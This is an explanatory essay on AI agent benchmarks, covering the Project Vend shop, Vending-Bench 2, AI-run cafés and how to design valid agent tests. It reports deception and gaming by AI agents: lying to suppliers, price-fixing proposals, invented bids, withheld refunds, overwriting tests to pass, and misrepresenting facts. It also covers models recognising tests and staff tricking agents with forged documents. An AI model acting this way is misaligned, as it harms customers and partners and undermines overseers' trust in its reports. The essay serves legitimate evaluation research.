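Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. The business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Another agent designed and sold clothing and other branded goods.

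The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, although it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

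The model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Changes to the harness alone made a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3. The customers also behaved differently, because many employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted in a poll to name the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

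Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further when Anthropic lent them a machine. According to the newspaper, one of them forged a board document that suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters got the machine to give away all its stock and go bankrupt.

### A harder simulation

Andon Labs used what it had learned from real machines to design Vending-Bench 2. Each run covers a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the main additions: suppliers who try to exploit the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds.

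The table gives average final balances from 2026, to the nearest $100, for runs that again started with $500. Most come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, its public leaderboard, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The two lowest are approximate figures that Futurism reported after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
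| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about $5,500 |

Andon Labs estimates by calculation that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. No person is known to have played the full year.

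Newer models don't always do better. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored so much worse than Opus 4.7 that his team suspected a fault in the benchmark. He then read that Anthropic had removed some training meant to teach business skills. If that was the cause, part of Opus 4.7's score reflected training specific to business tasks. A score can also fall because the model recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the original paper's demand model, including its reference prices and elasticities. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

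In the harder simulation, the agents themselves also cheated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Fable 5 also proposed fixing prices with its competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented suppliers' bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In September, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Claudius lost money by being too generous, and Anthropic's two reports on it describe nothing like this cheating.

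It is unclear whether these agents would treat real people the same way. Petersson quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. A final balance doesn't reveal such reasoning. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a larger vending business, argues more generally that final outcomes alone explain little about why agents succeed or fail.

### From a fridge to a café

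Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Petersson says the machines hardly worked at first and more or less worked six months later, and that running them eventually became too easy. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that AI-run stores and cafés followed within a year.

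Neither business Petersson describes in detail was doing well by June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm, where it spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply it. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was harder to fool and seemed to do better, but the publicity around the café's opening had also died down. When asked to justify the opening hours, GPT-5.5 said it had made no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time.

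In San Francisco, a series of Claude models ran a shop called Andon Market. Between early March and late June it took in $17,194 from 512 sales. Computing for the models cost $15,744, or 92% of revenue, not counting rent, wages and stock. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The manager had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. A visitor in September found no customers in the shop.

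### Simulation and shop compared

The table compares the original simulation with the office shop.

| Failure | Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Prices too low | GPT-4o mini outsold the person but earned less | Claudius sold metal cubes below cost |
| False beliefs about the business | Agents assumed that goods had arrived | Claudius invented a colleague and a payment account |
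| Bizarre episodes | Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI | Claudius claimed to be a person in a blazer |
| Discounts and gifts on request | Impossible | Frequent |
| Tricks by customers | Impossible | False votes, forged documents |
| Breaking the law by accident | Not tested | Onion contract, illegal wage |

The simulation gave a useful warning that an agent could run a business sensibly for weeks and then lose track of the facts. But it used a formula to simulate customers, so although the agent could bargain with suppliers, as the human player did, no customer could ask it for a discount. The simulation therefore could not reveal the weakness that cost Claudius so much. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in to customers so easily because it was trained to be helpful, and that tendency matters much less when customers cannot make requests.

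Real customers also helped Claudius. One employee suggested taking orders in advance, which Claudius turned into a service, and others told it when it was wrong. In the simulation, an agent that stopped using its tools received only the same short message telling it to continue. Human feedback may be one reason Claudius recovered from its strange episode within a day or so, while most simulated agents never recovered from theirs.

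Vending-Bench 2 narrowed the gap by adding dishonest suppliers and unhappy customers. Its designers already knew about these pressures, but an onion contract or a forged board resolution would have been hard to predict. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far".

Scores in the simulation were also a poor guide to real profits. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of more than four times its starting money, though it ended only one of its five runs with more cash than it began with. The newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the office. Gemini 3 Pro earned about $5,000 in the simulated year, and its successor lost $6,000 in Stockholm within three months. Neither comparison is fair, because the models differed and a café is much harder to run than a vending machine. To check whether the scores predict real profits, someone would need to run several models in both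 settings and compare the rankings.

The office shop was an unusual business as well. Its customers worked for the company that made the model, knew the shop was an experiment, and often tried to break it for fun. Ordinary customers would probably try to trick it less often, but they might also complain more or shop elsewhere. With so few shops, a single purchase of tungsten could decide the result.

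Andon Labs is trying to get around this by copying a real business, with the agent's full history, and continuing it as a simulation. Petersson says that agents are much less likely to notice the change, especially in the first few turns. One test used a real mistake at an AI-run radio station, where a Gemini model had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Twenty-five refusals are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that played the song 10% of the time would still refuse all 25 requests about 7% of the time (0.9^25). The method works best for a single decision like this one, because the longer a copied shop runs, the more its results depend on simulated customers.

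## How to design a benchmark for agents

A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores correlate, across systems, with results outside the benchmark. Researchers could measure this for Vending-Bench by comparing how several models rank on it with how they rank at running real shops. Predictive validity is one kind of evidence for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers claim.

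Researchers often compare rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n systems without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models come 1st to 5th in the simulation, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in real shops. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the shop order were random, there would still be about a 7% chance (8 of the 120 possible orders) of a correlation of 0.8 or more.

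Correlations between test scores can easily mislead when they come from only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests of agent safety. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions tended to carry out more harmful requests themselves (ρ = −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

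A high correlation can mislead too, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Louis Zhu, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for most of what 12 benchmarks had in common, and that release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Almost any benchmark would therefore seem to predict how well models run a shop, since newer models are probably better at both. A useful benchmark should predict profits better than general test scores or release dates do.

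Correcting a benchmark's flaws may not make it much better at predicting performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests of common sense with their reworked versions. The new versions ranked models much as the originals had and were not substantially better predictors.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. If every agent scored exactly twice its real success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two agents, but deciding whether to use an agent at all requires knowing how often it will succeed.

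### Audits of current benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused existing material, which can limit what a score means. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict its performance with larger numbers.

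Benchmarks for agents can fail in more ways than other benchmarks because they need a working environment and a program to judge what the agent did there. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turned known problems into a checklist with two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program passes the agent if and only if it completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven the second.

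The benchmark τ-bench tests agents on customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The scoring program passed an agent on these tasks if the booking records stayed the same. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, agents could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the tests with one that always passed.

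Other faults made agents look worse than they were. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 problems that used the Chrome browser had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from a larger set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

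OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, while Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If those tasks were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

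But models solved some nearly impossible tasks, apparently because they had been trained on the answers. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote out the exact fix for one task when given a short extract from its description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing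 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Similar faults are common in other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure is approximate, because on one benchmark the model found only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently identified, and some of its other findings may have been false alarms.

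In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate computers and concluded that 23 (15.3%) were wrongly recorded as failures. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded but the scoring program rejected its answer, and in seven the task was broken. They did not review any recorded successes, so the study cannot show how often agents passed when they should have failed. When errors run in both directions, adding or subtracting a few points cannot correct a benchmark's scores.

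### Passing tests and doing the job

Even a sound test may measure only part of a job. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, expect documentation, tests and a consistent style as well as working code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and none was ready to use. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but METR estimated that they would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task.

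In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

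METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without it, the difference would have been about 35 points. Overall, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

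The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. The method still applies, but it must include changes written by humans, because without them METR would have blamed the models for disagreements that also arise over human work.

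### Models that recognise a test

A score is also harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use, including both conversations and coding sessions. The measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

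These results come from asking the models directly, so they do not show how often a model thinks about testing while it works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts differently from prompts in real use. This does not show that the difference affects their behaviour.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect depends on the type of test. In a mathematics test it still has to solve the problems, although it could fail on purpose or look for a shortcut. Tests of honesty or restraint are more vulnerable, because a model that knows what the testers want may be able to pass without behaving that way elsewhere. It may also behave worse than usual if it believes nobody will be harmed, as when Claude Fable 5 reasoned that a simulated customer did not need a refund. In both cases, the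 score may reflect only how the model behaves in tests.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Designers can at least measure how recognisable their benchmark is, using a method like that of Li and colleagues.

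### A benchmark for an office assistant

Suppose a company wants to test how well AI agents can find documents, arrange meetings and answer routine emails. It writes 100 tasks, and an agent completes 60. If the tasks are unrelated, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The agent's success rate on all tasks of this kind is then probably between 50% and 70%.

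Writing 100 unrelated tasks is a lot of work. The company would more likely invent 20 small offices, each with its own staff, calendar and files, and write five tasks for each. The tasks in such a family are related, because an agent that misreads an office's calendar may fail several of them. Real work has a similar structure, and *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines how far the fate of agents' code changes depends on the project. If the correlation within a family is 0.5, the standard error is

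4.9 × √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 4.9 × √3 ≈ 8.5 percentage points

The likely range is now 43% to 77%, and the 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 unrelated ones. The table gives the standard error for other designs, assuming the same success rate and correlation.

| Families | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.5 |
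| 20 | 10 | 200 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.0 |

Adding more tasks to the same offices hardly helps, so the company should spend its effort on new offices.

The benchmark should also keep whole families of tasks private. If it published three tasks from each office and hid two, developers could adapt their agents to every office, and the hidden tasks would only test new requests in familiar surroundings. New CoinRun levels had the same limitation, which ARC-AGI-3's private games were meant to avoid.

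Holding out families makes the results less precise. With ten public and ten private offices, the standard error is 12 points for each half and 17 points for the difference between them, so an agent could score 20 points lower on the private half by chance. The company would need 58 private offices to bring the standard error of the private score down to 5 points.

Before testing real agents, the company should run an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that always gives the same answer. Suppose 15 of the 100 tasks are impossible, such as booking a room that doesn't exist, and the scoring program checks only that the calendar is unchanged. The agent that does nothing would then score 15%, just as doing nothing earns points in τ-bench. The company could fix this by requiring the agent to explain the problem to the user.

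The third baseline would have exposed a weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, recall is the share of unsafe records that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues found that five of 21 models had a lower F1 than this, although all five could distinguish somewhat between safe and unsafe records.

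Details that should not affect the answer need to vary, including names, date formats, the order of emails and file locations. If the right document is always the last in its folder, an agent can succeed by opening the last file, just as CoinRun agents succeeded by running to the right. The wording of requests should vary too, because disguising names alone lowered language models' scores on the blocks world. Bean and colleagues recommend such variations for the same reason. Reworded versions of a task belong to the same family, so they do not count as new evidence when the company calculates the standard error.

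The company should use the same harness for every agent and publish it along with the scores, since the harness can affect scores as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions a major upgrade to Epoch's harness in February 2026, so an increase in scores after that date may not be due to better models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes how the center checked its set-up by reproducing scores that OpenAI reported. It also documents the hardware used, which can affect the results. The office company should keep its simulated websites on its own servers, so that they do not change as OSWorld's did.

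Success rates alone do not show whether an agent is worth using, because computing can use up most of the revenue, as it did at Andon Market. If a person checks every result and redoes the failures, the average cost of a task is

cost = agent + checking + failure rate × redoing

Suppose a company pays $2.50 to check each result and $15 to have a task done by hand, which it does whenever the agent fails. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time brings the total to 2 + 2.50 + 0.4 × 15 = $10.50 per task. One that costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time brings it to 0.50 + 2.50 + 0.5 × 15, also $10.50. The first agent would rank higher on success rate, but the company would save the same amount with either.

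The company also needs to check whether its invented offices resemble real ones. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 programming tasks from five collections and found differences between every pair. It suggests that teams compare a benchmark's tasks with work they have already completed. The company could sort last month's requests by type and see which types its benchmark leaves out.

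The company could then give an agent some real requests and ask the staff who made those requests to judge the results, mixed with work by colleagues. If the staff accept 30% of the agent's work and 75% of their colleagues', the agent's adjusted rate is 30/75, or 40%, so a benchmark score of 60% would be too optimistic. To estimate predictive validity, the company would have to repeat this with many agents, preferably far more than seven.

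### The case against realism

Simulations are still useful because realistic tests are expensive. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach OpenAI calls "resource-intensive". Every new agent needs another round of reviews, whereas rerunning an automatic test costs only the computing.

Realistic tasks are also hard to grade. In an automated audit, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found major problems in 13.2% of mathematics tasks but in 38.4% of professional ones. The rates for medical and safety tasks were above 41%, so realism cannot be the only cause. Questions with several acceptable answers are hard to score in any setting.

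Dong and colleagues found that broken tasks caused five of the 23 failures they reviewed from AssistantBench, which uses the open web. In one case, the search engine returned an error and the agent then met a test designed to keep bots out. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, in which agents use business software and a program checks the records. With so few cases, though, the true error rate could still be around 12%.

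Records of real work often make poor test questions. OpenAI points out that people wrote the descriptions and tests behind SWE-Bench Pro to work together, often over long discussions. A developer who finds a description unclear can ask what it means, but the model has to guess. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing.

Even when a test result is correct, its cause may be unclear. If an agent fails to arrange a meeting in a real office, it may have misunderstood the request, or a colleague may have changed the calendar during the task. Repeating the task in a simulated office with a fixed calendar would rule out the second explanation. Pollack and Cohen defended this kind of control in their 1993 exchange with Hanks.

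Realistic-looking benchmarks may still leave out much of the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

Such benchmarks may also add little information to that from cheaper tests. In Louis Zhu's data, scores on four benchmarks of professional and similar work correlated with academic scores almost as strongly as with one another, and a statistical test found no separate ability behind the four. But several factors predicted their scores slightly better than one did, so a single measure of general ability leaves out some information.

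The office company could therefore use its simulation to compare agents often and find out why they fail, and use a small sample of real work to check the level of the scores. With 50 unrelated requests and a success rate near 60%, the standard error of the real-work result is about 7 points. The simulation's standard error is 8.5, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 11. A gap of 24 points, which METR found, would probably be detectable, but a gap of 10 points would not.
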